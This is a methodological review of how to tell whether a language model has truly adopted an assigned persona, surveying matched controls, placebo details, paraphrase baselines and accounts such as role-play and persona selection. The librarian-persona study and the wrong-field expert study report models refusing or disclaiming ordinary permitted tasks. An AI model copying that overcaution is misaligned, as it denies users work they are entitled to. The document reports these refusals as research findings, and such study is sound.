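# Matched controls for attributing changes in model behaviour to an adopted persona

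## What a claim of persona adoption says, and what else could explain the change

A persona is a described speaker, with traits, a history or views, whose answers a language model can produce. A model has adopted a persona if it answers from that speaker's standpoint as though it were the model's own. The evidence for adoption is usually a change in behaviour. For example, a model told "you are a reckless trader" might choose a coin flip for £110 over a certain £50 more often than it did without that sentence. The model may have adopted the trader persona, but the change could also come from the word "reckless", the hint about what the user wants, or the longer prompt.

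In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one of three socioeconomic personas and had it play simulated gambling machines. Under the "Poor" persona, the model labelled its own strategy risk-seeking in 85% of rounds, and its sessions ran 34 times longer than under the "Rich" persona. The researchers argue that this behaviour goes beyond what the prompt prescribes, because the prompt only told the poor player to take calculated risks. They may be right, but each persona also came with a stated balance and a goal. Since the prompt encouraged risk-taking without specifying how much, the amount could be due to the identity, the balance, the goal or something else.

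*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) has a tidier design. The researchers added a persona to every agent's system prompt, varied no other text, and didn't mention the foraging task in the personas. They fitted a risk parameter to the agents' choices, which was 0.33 for the cautious persona, 0.70 for the neutral one and 1.40 for the risky one, compared with 0.739 for people. Since every agent had a persona, the presence of extra text alone can't explain that ordering. However, each persona also stated what the agent intended to do when a choice carried risk, which is close to an instruction.

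### How text in the context changes the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(w_n+1 | w_1 … w_n), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, called the context. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. The description of the trader, the question about the coin flip and the first half of the model's reply are all in this one sequence, with no separate channel for the persona, and any part of the sequence can affect the next token.

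In a chat model, the sequence is divided into messages, each labelled with a chat role: system (standing instructions, usually from whoever built the application), user (the person typing) or assistant (the model's own turns). Training teaches the model to treat these labels differently. Formats vary. Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role, so in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) the persona instruction sits inside the user's message, before the task. The effect of the format is easiest to see when it is removed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting, it continued the text with the metadata of a programming notebook.

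Researchers induce personas in four main ways. A prompt describes the speaker and tells the model to be that speaker. In-context examples show the speaker's answers, or facts about the speaker, and leave the model to continue the pattern. Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Fine-tuning trains the model further on suitable examples, which changes its weights, so the effect lasts beyond a single conversation.

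### Five explanations for one shift

Suppose the trader prompt is "You are a reckless trader. You love big swings. You hate leaving money idle." The adoption explanation is that the model takes more coin flips because the context has assigned the trader's point of view to the model itself. Wording the prompt with "you are" or "I am" assigns the point of view in this way, unlike wording it with "Smith is".

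According to the content explanation, the words in the prompt change the model's answers, and the standpoint makes no difference. Words like "reckless" and "big swings" tend to occur near bold choices in the training text, so they make bold answers more likely whoever they describe. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found a case of this kind. They changed only the risk preference of a described user, and the models' choice between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one also changed. That could still be faithful to the persona, since someone who likes risk might also like vivid colours. So the researchers added a sentence stating that the user had no consistent preference in colour saturation. Across 477 test scenarios, some of which paired time preference with sound instead of risk with colour, the choice on which the user was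 described as neutral still shifted by more than their threshold in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. The models reported the neutral preference correctly when asked. When the description stated a definite preference instead, the figure fell to between 0% and 3.6%.

This is hard to explain if the model simply answers as the person described. Ren and colleagues also intervened on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. They traced most of the drift to the moment when the model weighs the options and reads the risk description directly. Blocking that route cut the drift by 72.1% to 87.8%, but it also weakened the intended effect on risky choices, so the intended effect and the unwanted drift seem to share that route.

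Following an instruction doesn't require the model to adopt a standpoint either. "You are a reckless trader" is a fairly transparent way to ask for risky picks, and developers train chat models to give people what they ask for. Some persona prompts ask almost directly. One template in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tells the model to behave throughout the conversation as a highly risk-seeking individual. The paper also includes personality profiles with no risk vocabulary, which describe the risk-seeking pole as open-minded, outgoing and assertive, among other traits. These profiles leave out the obvious rule and the obvious words, but effects can persist without them. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), changing GPT-4o's assigned scores on the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology,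 pushed it towards risk-averse or risk-seeking choices. Looser associations could still explain such effects, because text about adventurous, sociable people is fairly often also about people who take chances.

A model might also predict what the trader would choose without speaking as the trader. One prompt format in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) describes a survey respondent in the third person and asks for the respondent's selection, A or B, without putting the model in the respondent's place. A model told "you are a reckless trader" could be making the same kind of prediction and reporting it in the first person. Models can sometimes predict behaviour without using the prediction to choose their own actions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on repeated games in which a model could predict an opponent's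 pattern without immediately acting on the prediction.

The least interesting explanation is general disturbance, meaning that any added text shifts the answers a bit. This shift can look like a trait. If a model takes the coin flip 20% of the time, and an irrelevant paragraph turns half of its answers into random picks between the two options, the share of coin flips rises to 35%, which a careless reader could mistake for an appetite for risk. Pham and colleagues, who put risk personas into a simulated race between AI companies, guard against this with two comparison conditions, one with no persona sentence and one with a neutral sentence of matched length. The concern is justified, because in *The Quine Test* (2026), models that read a model's written description of itself changed their choices only modestly more than models that read unrelated text of the same length.

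An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing the wording while still asking the model for its own choice. A quoted-text control presents the trader's sentences as another person's words, such as lines from a novel, without asking the model to speak as him. A second control keeps the vocabulary but removes the speaker, as in "recklessness is a love of big swings and a dislike of idle money". A third uses non-agent text, which has no speaker to adopt, such as a paragraph about ocean currents.

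| If the cause is | Words quoted as someone else's | Words made impersonal | Unrelated prose, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Shift disappears, or nearly | Disappears | Disappears |
| Content | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Disappears |
| Instruction-following | Disappears, unless the quotation works as a hint | Disappears for a description, stays for a rule ("prefer the riskier option") | Disappears |
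| Prediction about a character | Disappears for the model's own choice, stays if the question is what the trader would choose | Disappears | Disappears |
| General disturbance | Stays | Stays | Stays, at about the same size |

A shift that disappears when the persona description is merely quoted counts against content and disturbance, but fits adoption, instruction-following and prediction equally well. The impersonal rule helps test for instruction-following. If a model takes just as many coin flips under "prefer the riskier option" as under the trader persona, there is no need to explain the shift by adoption of the persona. Prediction is harder to distinguish from adoption, because a model that works out what the trader would do and then does it will match an adopting model on every question that the trader's character settles. Several of these causes probably operate at once.

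### Raw shift and adoption contrast

Most persona studies report a difference between two averages, and a lot hangs on which two. Call the model's average behaviour with the persona T. Its behaviour under an ordinary assistant prompt, or no prompt, is the generic baseline, B. A matched control, M, keeps everything about the treatment except the one factor that is supposed to do the work. Then:

- raw shift = T − B
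- adoption contrast = T − M
- T − B = (T − M) + (M − B)

The last bracket is the effect of the control text by itself. The raw shift equals the adoption contrast only when that bracket is zero, meaning the trader's words have no effect unless they apply to the model. In an invented example, a model picks the coin flip 20% of the time at baseline, 70% as the reckless trader, and 55% after reading the trader's words as a quotation. The raw shift is 50 percentage points and the adoption contrast is 15. If the model also picked the coin flip 70% of the time under the control, the adoption contrast would be zero, but the raw shift would still be 50 points.

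The value of a contrast also depends on its control. Subtracting the result for the ocean-currents paragraph leaves the effect of adoption mixed with the effects of content, instruction-following and prediction, while subtracting the result for the quoted version removes only the effect of content from that mixture.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a paired evaluation, is a typical example of measuring the raw shift. It defines its effect as the with-persona mean minus the no-persona mean. On that measure, personas improved aggregate task scores in most models and lowered strict instruction-following accuracy. This is the right measure for deciding whether to put a persona in a product, but it can't show that the model took up the persona's standpoint. The study's style ratings suggest that output can shift without the model fully taking up that standpoint,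 since models scored relatively well on the register of a role and generally lower on embodying its perspective.

Many studies instead compare two opposite personas, which has a similar problem. In simulated investment decisions, Ren and colleagues attached irrelevant colour labels to the brochures of two funds. The estimated effect of the risk persona changed by 25.5 percentage points, although the models' self-reports of having no colour preference were accurate.

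### Two accounts that make adoption a serious hypothesis

With so many cheaper explanations around, why take adoption seriously? The best reasons come from two accounts of what chat models are.

Shanahan and colleagues start from the dialogue prompt, the hidden text that turns a raw predictor into a conversational system. The prompt sets the scene, briefly describes one participant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then the reply expected from someone who fits the description, and in this sense the system role-plays the character. They offer the term "role play" as a remedy for anthropomorphism because it lets people talk about a character's beliefs and goals without ascribing any to the network. In their account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far (a "superposition of simulacra") and narrows it as the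 conversation goes on. They therefore consider the picture of an actor with a fixed part too simple.

Their illustration is the game of 20 questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, and then asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. By analogy, a model told to be a reckless trader keeps open a range of possible characters, including different traders and perhaps some non-traders. They also hold that there is no authentic voice underneath and that it is "role-play all the way down".

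In this account, adoption is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on the words "you are". A quoted passage could also change which character seems to be speaking, so a large effect of quotation would not refute the account. This makes it harder to test with the controls above than it first appears. The account is also limited to base models, which have had no training after the prediction stage, and it leaves open how well the metaphor applies after fine-tuning.

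Marks and colleagues extend the idea to exactly those fine-tuned models. Pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict a huge body of text, teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later stage that makes it a usable product, refines one of them, whom they call the Assistant. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts:

1. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas.
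2. Post-training updates that distribution. Each example of an input and an output counts as evidence, raising the weight of hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that output and lowering the weight of the rest.
3. The result is still a distribution, which chance and the context of a given conversation narrow further.
4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determiner of the system's behaviour, so the way to predict the system is to ask what the Assistant would do.

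A persona prompt, on this account, is more evidence about who is speaking.

They offer three kinds of evidence. The first concerns how training generalises. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had never seen a demonstration. They also cite emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. The second kind is behaviour that looks borrowed from human characters, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing of "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings. The third comes from inside the networks. Injecting internal features that are active when a person in the training text is being sarcastic or secretive makes the Assistant behave the same way. A direction that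 encodes being an AI assistant also already exists in the pre-trained versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

The internal evidence is probably the strongest, because the researchers intervened and saw the behaviour change as a result. The results on generalisation are harder to interpret. The question "What sort of person would say this?" has many possible answers, so a theory built on it could also have explained some of the opposite results. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. In the Pangolin case, the model may simply have stored a rule during training and followed it when the name appeared.

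Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything, that it is one coherent persona across contexts, or that models always stay in character. They discuss awkward cases, such as a model that contradicts itself within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and attribute most of them to a faulty simulation of the Assistant. One of their experiments is harder to explain. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", the outcome that led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The underlying pre-trained model showed no such bias across many variants. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. They list several explanations, from traits leaking between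 personas to a network with preferences of its own, and say that their observations don't settle which is correct. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short statement of the same argument, expresses confidence that persona selection is an important part of current assistants' behaviour. It leaves open how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold as post-training grows.

### The deflationary reading

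A claim of persona adoption can be made without assuming that a persona is a thing inside the network. On a deflationary reading, "persona" is a name for a pattern of conditioning, in which certain text makes certain answers more likely together. Some technical definitions add little to that. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses and measures its expression by the responses' average score on the trait. *R²A* (2026) puts a hidden persona state z between prompt and behaviour. The system selects z from the context and then acts on it, and the formula sums over the possible values of z. But these two steps need not exist as separate modules, as the researchers note. Any conditional distribution can be rewritten with a hidden variable in the middle, so the formula alone is not evidence for or against the deflationary reading. Shanahan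 and colleagues likewise take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters.

If the same words change the model's behaviour equally whether they describe the model or a stranger, then calling the change persona adoption explains nothing beyond the effect of the words. A difference between the two cases would rule out the simplest deflationary view, that only vocabulary matters. A more careful deflationist could still argue that "you" is part of the context like any other word.

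A single internal cause behind the same set of traits, however researchers induced them, would be stronger evidence of persona adoption. Marks and colleagues point to persona vectors, which are steering vectors built from the difference between a model's activations with and without a trait. Prompts, examples and training data can all raise or lower activation along these vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) bases its philosophical argument on similar evidence that some personas, including the assistant and an "evil" one, appear to have dedicated mechanisms. It is hard to determine whether such a vector represents a speaker or only a topic.

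*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B takes on the beliefs of 15 historical figures when given their identities. With a system prompt, the model claimed the identity 100% of the time but scored only 59.0 out of 100 for agreement with the figure's worldview. With fine-tuning, it claimed the identity 98.4% of the time and scored 86.8 for agreement. The model's internal representations of what is true did not shift to match under either method. This counts against the view that an adopted persona replaces the model's own view of the facts. It fits the role-play account quite well, since Shanahan and colleagues never held that the system literally believes what it says in character.

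The Assistant may be a special case. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how spread out a model's next-word probabilities were after it read various texts. They were least spread out when a model in its default Assistant persona read text it had written in that persona, and more spread out when personas were mismatched. The paper suggests that likelihood and familiarity from training both contribute, which is compatible with a deflationary view. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in self-recognition, in which other personas judge text using the Assistant as their reference point, a pattern that doesn't extend to personas in general. If the Assistant is a special case, evidence that it is more than a pattern of conditioning would not automatically apply to a reckless trader persona that lasts for only one prompt.

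## Persona prompts compared with reworded prompts and irrelevant details

A persona prompt adds words to the context, and language models often react to changes in wording that shouldn't matter. Before attributing a change to the reckless trader persona, an experimenter needs to know how much the answers change when the same persona is described in different words, or when irrelevant details are added to the prompt.

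*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) gave seven models sociodemographic profiles (age, gender and similar facts) and asked for subjective judgements on seven datasets. The profiles changed the answers, but prompt phrasing and model family also had a strong influence. Phrasing varies so much in this field that two studies of the same persona can have almost no prompt text in common. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) covers nine common formats, which combine three ways of assigning the role ("You are a", "Think of a" or an interview) with three ways of giving the demographic (a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", a structured one such as "a person of gender female", or a name such as Ms. Garcia).

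### Paraphrases of the default role

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured sensitivity to wording directly. They put a one-line persona ("You are a ...") before each question, using 162 personas from 12 categories such as religions, professions and political figures. Their seven models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. The five datasets covered common misconceptions, exam questions, social stereotypes, attitude questionnaires and ratings of offensive tweets. They used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, written by GPT-4, as a control. They also ran every question with no persona.

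The paraphrases all describe roughly the same speaker. If a model scores 60% as a helpful assistant and 63% as a supportive aide, the three-point gap can't come from a difference in character, so it shows how much rewording alone changes the score. If a persona's score falls well outside the spread of the paraphrases' scores, rewording alone doesn't explain the difference. The models always produced their most likely answer, so sampling randomness doesn't contribute to that spread.

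Scores varied more across personas than across paraphrases in every evaluation, and the paraphrases mostly scored close to the prompt with no persona. On the misconceptions test, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona ("asexual person") and its worst ("person with fascism ideology"). GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points. Some rankings also held across models, which would be unlikely if the models were reacting arbitrarily to wording. The atheist persona was among the ten most accurate on the misconceptions test in all seven models, and personas with more education did better on average on the exam questions.

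The gap between best and worst exaggerates the result somewhat, because 162 personas have more chances to produce an extreme score than 30 paraphrases do. If all the scores were drawn from one normal distribution, the larger group's range would still be about 30% wider. Significance tests also do a poor job of separating personas from paraphrases. On the attitude questionnaires, Luz de Araujo and Roth found significant differences among the regular personas in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, and among the paraphrases in 35 of 49. A researcher who tested only for "any difference" would have mistaken rewordings of one assistant for assistants with different attitudes.

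A bigger weakness is that all the paraphrases reword the default role, where chat models are probably most stable. The refusals suggest that other personas are more sensitive to wording. Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". These terms aren't perfect synonyms, but they are close enough to show that results from a single phrasing are weak evidence for a claim about a persona. Rewording every persona several times, and treating the wordings as a random sample, would give a fairer comparison.

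One of their results looks a lot like the model adopting the persona. Some questions in the stereotype test don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". On those questions, models given a persona were more likely than average to pick the persona's own group, and to do so where that answer contradicted the stereotype. With a gay persona, for example, the model was less biased against gay people but also less accurate on questions about them. The model may have favoured the group it was told it belonged to, or the word "gay" in the prompt may have been enough to make that group a likelier answer. Separating these explanations would take a prompt that mentions gay people without telling the model that it is gay. No paraphrase of "helpful assistant" does this.

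### Details that should not matter

Real personas include facts about a person, which the paraphrases lack. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) compared cultural cues with placebos, details such as a favourite planet or a house number that look personal but shouldn't influence the answer. They tested Llama 3, Mistral v0.2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on two datasets meant to be sensitive to culture and two meant to be neutral. One of the neutral datasets was the exam questions that Luz de Araujo and Roth used. The answers of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly on both kinds of dataset. A cultural cue shouldn't change the answer to an exam question, so for the other three models, a shift on the cultural datasets isn't enough to show that the model took up a cultural point of view.

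Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared demographic prompts with placebo prompts that had nearly the same wording. GPT-4o and Claude rated how polite or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. Both prompts began "You are a person of". The demographic prompt then listed a gender, race, age, occupation and education, while the placebo prompt listed a height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys, all picked at random. Because both prompts assign the model a standpoint, the comparison changes only the kind of fact given.

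Adding a demographic persona to the prompt changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points and its politeness ratings by 0.25. For Claude the figures were 0.16 and 0.21. Placebo details, such as a zodiac sign or house number, also changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the demographic personas did. But GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed more for non-binary personas (0.29 points) than for men (0.18) or women (0.20), whereas no particular zodiac sign or house number stood out. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts have a more systematic effect than irrelevant information.

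That conclusion is plausible but not firm. They averaged absolute differences, so increases and decreases in ratings both add to the total. They also ran each experiment once at the default settings, under which a chat model's answers usually vary a little between runs. Asking the same question twice would probably also have produced a difference above zero, and without that figure it is hard to say how much of the 0.19 came from the persona. The non-binary result is based on 124 ratings.

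Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, turned irrelevance into a formal requirement. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with right answers, in areas such as mathematics, law and logic puzzles. The advantage of a persona p on a task T is the accuracy M with the persona minus the accuracy with the empty persona ∅:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Robustness is the lowest advantage among the irrelevant personas, which were 12 first names and 6 favourite colours. A model that ignores these details should score zero.

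Most models fell well short of this. The robustness score differed significantly from zero in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the detail was a name or a colour. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust. The researchers tried remedies, such as telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answer, but these helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

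Picking the worst persona makes a significant drop more likely by chance. If names had no effect, and each of 12 independent comparisons had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop, at least one would show it 26% of the time. With six colours, this would happen 14% of the time. Unless the tests correct for this selection, the low end of the reported range is about what chance would produce. The high end is more than chance would produce, and a regression that doesn't select the worst case also found a significant average loss from irrelevant personas.

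The same study tested whether relevant attributes help. Expert personas matched or beat the empty persona in 78% to 100% of tasks. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each step up in the persona's education, 0.8 with each step towards a narrower specialism, and 0.2 with each step towards the right subject. So the models responded only slightly to what the persona was supposed to know. These averages aren't quite comparable with a worst case of 30 points, but an experimenter who tried one expert with one name could easily mistake the effect of the name for the effect of the expertise.

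An irrelevant detail can still carry meaning. "Fatima" suggests a religion and perhaps a region, and other researchers use first names because they signal race. A favourite colour is a cleaner placebo for a maths problem, but it would be a bad one for the reckless trader because Ren and colleagues found a link between risk and colour.

### Expert personas and repeated trials

In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) put each question to six models 25 times per condition to deal with noise. The twelve conditions were a baseline and eleven personas: eight world-class experts (in fields such as physics, law and history), a layperson, a young child and a toddler. They used 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 others in engineering, law and chemistry.

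On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). On the other questions, only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained significantly from any expert persona. Its gains were modest, such as 8.9 points as an engineering expert (3.3 to 14.8). The low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy, and all three did so for o4-mini on the science questions.

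One model got better at physics when prompted to act as a confused child, and adopting a child's point of view is not a plausible explanation. Basil and colleagues call the gain a quirk of the model. It could also be due to chance, since eleven personas, six models and two sets of questions make 132 comparisons. The result is a reason for caution about treating a single significant persona effect as evidence that a model has adopted a character.

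Twenty-five repeats give a good estimate of how much a model's answers vary under one prompt, but they don't measure sensitivity to wording, because every expert prompt followed the same template. The baseline also included a role, since its system prompt told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant". The expert personas' failure to improve on that baseline therefore doesn't show how they compare with no role at all. The drop for the toddler persona is also hard to attribute to one cause. A prompt that describes a speaker who thinks the moon is made of cheese encourages wrong answers whether the model adopts the toddler's standpoint, follows the hint or continues a text about ignorance.

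When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the ground that it lacked the relevant expertise, although the prompt had not told it to refuse any questions.

### A librarian of matched length

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a programming test. They wrote biographies, each several paragraphs long, for three personas: Maya, a thorough senior engineer; Ron, a minimalist engineer from small start-ups; and Linnea, a research librarian. Linnea's biography was the control. It matched the others in length but contained nothing about engineering, writing code or declining to write it. A neutral system prompt served as a baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 12 programming tasks five times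 under each of the four prompts, for a total of 480 completions.

As Linnea, Opus opened 55 of 60 responses by saying, in effect, that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. The average share of automated tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. Responses without code scored zero, so the 48 with code must have averaged about 0.84, and the 12 refusals account for roughly three quarters of the fall. GPT-5.5, given the same biography, wrote the code without disclaimers or refusals, and its score went from 0.97 to 0.95.

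Before the experiment, Salomon and colleagues predicted that Linnea would be equivalent to the baseline if a persona's content mattered and its length didn't. On Opus she was far from equivalent, and they conclude that her effect comes from the prompt's content and not its length. The comparison with the baseline can't establish this by itself, because the two prompts differ in both length and content. The comparison with Maya is better evidence, because her biography was about as long as Linnea's. Opus scored 0.87 with it. The disclaimers also mention Linnea's profession, which prompt length could hardly explain.

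They counted the disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them, and they label that result exploratory. The planned analysis found a significant difference between the models in how personas affected correctness, but it was no longer significant in a reanalysis that treated the 12 tasks as the independent units (p = 0.116). A difference in the length of the visible output remained significant. The study included only one non-engineering persona and two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

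A persona's biography can easily contain an instruction. Opus wrote 30% less text as Ron, which could reflect a minimalist persona, but Ron's biography says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates' code, and the model may just have acted on that sentence. Linnea's text has no such cue, so her case is stronger evidence against the simplest kind of instruction-following, in which a model does what a sentence in the prompt describes. A subtler kind is still possible, because developers often use system prompts to limit what a product will do, and a model trained on such prompts could treat "you are a librarian" as a limit on its job. Salomon and colleagues describe the persona as a soft instruction competing with the model's habit of helping. They add that more training in role-play would predict the same outcome.

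### Response length as part of the effect

Experimenters can match the length of their prompts, but response length can depend on the persona, because the model writes the response after reading it. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* compares responses to requests from real conversations, each run with and without its role phrase, such as "as a data scientist". Responses with the persona scored higher for expert depth and for complete, usable procedures, but they were also longer, and a longer answer has more room for both.

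A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, and so creates a link between them that the treatment didn't cause. In a study of exercise and health, age is a typical confounder because it affects both. Response length can't be a confounder here, because the response doesn't exist yet when the researcher assigns the persona. It is a mediator, a step on the path from persona to outcome. The persona leads to more elaboration, which leads to more detail. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the persona's effect and leaves only the part that doesn't pass through length.

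The researchers examined that narrower question in two ways, using the Qwen models, whose answers had lengthened most. They kept only pairs of responses with a length ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and separately adjusted for length in a regression.

| Change with persona (five-point scale) | All pairs | Similar length | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete procedure | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
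| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

About half or more of the gain in depth and procedure was associated with longer answers, but a clear gain remained in pairs of answers matched for length. The small rise in unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics or citations, disappeared in these pairs. The persona could still have caused that rise by making the model write more, and so invent more. The matched pairs also need some caution, because they are the cases in which the persona did not lengthen the answer much, and these may be unusual in other ways.

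Obedience to explicit constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points across the eight models, and length explained little of the drop. The odds of meeting a constraint with a persona were 0.124 times the odds without one, or 0.127 times after adjusting for length. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern and forbade commas. Without a persona, the model returned just the pattern. As an "analyst", it added a professional explanation that contained four commas, although it noted that the pattern had none.

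A persona that made models follow explicit instructions less well can't have worked by making them generally more obedient. It may still have acted as one more instruction that competed with the others. The study can't rule this out because it compared the persona only with no role. A role irrelevant to the task would have shown whether any "as a ..." phrase has the same effect.

### Choices that a persona should leave alone

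The placebo studies vary an irrelevant detail and look at a relevant outcome. The phone-case experiment by Ren and colleagues did the reverse. Their measure of sensitivity is the total variation distance between the model's choices for a risk-seeking user and for a cautious one:

S = TV(π(· | T = +1), π(· | T = −1))

Here T is the risk setting and π gives the probability of each option. With two options, S is the difference between two probabilities. If a model picks the tangerine case 60% of the time for the risk-seeker and 40% for the cautious user, S is 0.20. Ren and colleagues counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. For a user with no colour preference, the split should stay the same when only the attitude to risk changes, though it doesn't have to be even.

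Besides the simulated scenarios, they tried 160 newly written questions. Even when the prompt said that the user had no preference, the choices shifted on between 51% and 81% of these questions, depending on the model. In 1,240 scenario comparisons, a model shifted both when the prompt included no statement about the second attribute and when it stated no preference, and the two shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of them. Associations between risk and colour would produce such agreement, but general disturbance wouldn't. A change in time preference also moved most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, so the effect wasn't confined to matching bold people with bold colours. When the options were red and blue of equal saturation, though, two models shifted on almost no questions and two others on more than four fifths.

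A model that ignored the persona would pass this test perfectly, and a model can look selective because the persona has become weaker. The persona must therefore also keep its intended effect. Ren and colleagues required the risk description to keep at least 90% of its influence on risky choices. Stating a preference for muted colours stopped the colour choices from moving but cut that influence to 82.2% in Qwen3-32B.

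If the reckless trader prompt makes the model choose coin flips more often, researchers should also test choices that recklessness doesn't determine, such as which phone case to pick. If those choices change too, the prompt is affecting more than the model's attitude to risk.

### Different cues for the same group

If a model responded to an identity itself, different ways of indicating it should have similar effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts indicated the user's race or gender through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and sometimes indicated race through dialect.

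For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts. The correlation was about 0.66 between different cue types for the same racial group, and about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue type. The way a prompt indicated race therefore mattered more than which race it indicated. Shifts from three lists of names with little overlap correlated at about 0.99, while shifts from dialect correlated with those from other cues at only about 0.49. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users than to White users with some cues, and less favourable with others.

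All these correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because every movement is measured from the same baseline answer, so any noise in that baseline affects both of the movements being correlated. The inflation applies to both the 0.66 and the 0.98, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

The cues describe the user, not the model, so the experiment doesn't directly test adoption. It does show that different cues for the same demographic identity aren't interchangeable, because a name, a dialect and a label each have their own linguistic features, which cause some of the effect. There is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also be true when the prompt says "you are". A claim that a model adopted a particular identity is much better supported if several different kinds of cue for that identity change the answers in the same way.

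### Why these controls leave the cause open

| Comparison | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and paraphrases of the default role | "You are", the question | The character, its vocabulary and any hint about how to behave |
| Persona and irrelevant details | "You are", some facts about a person | The relevant facts, with their vocabulary and hints |
| Two biographies of equal length | "You are", the length and style of the text | The subject matter and its implications for the task |
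| Same request with and without a role | The task and its constraints | The entire role phrase |
| Two cues for one identity | The identity | The wording and its associations |

Together these experiments make it very unlikely that persona effects are only noise from rewording. Results varied more across personas than across paraphrases, demographic details seem to have more regular effects than house numbers, and a librarian's biography changed Opus's behaviour in a way that an engineer's didn't. But nearly all of these findings concern specific models and prompts, and the effect can be close to zero on a different model, as it was for GPT-5.5.

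None of the comparisons changes the assigned point of view while keeping the words the same. Suppose a model takes the coin flip between 18% and 23% of the time under thirty paraphrases of "helpful assistant", and 70% of the time under the reckless trader prompt. Variation between paraphrases can't account for the difference. But only the trader prompt contains the words "reckless" and "big swings" and suggests that the user wants risky choices. The gap between 70% and the paraphrases is the combined effect of the vocabulary, the suggestion and the assigned point of view. Adding more paraphrases would make the estimate of that combined effect more precise, but wouldn't show how much each part contributes.

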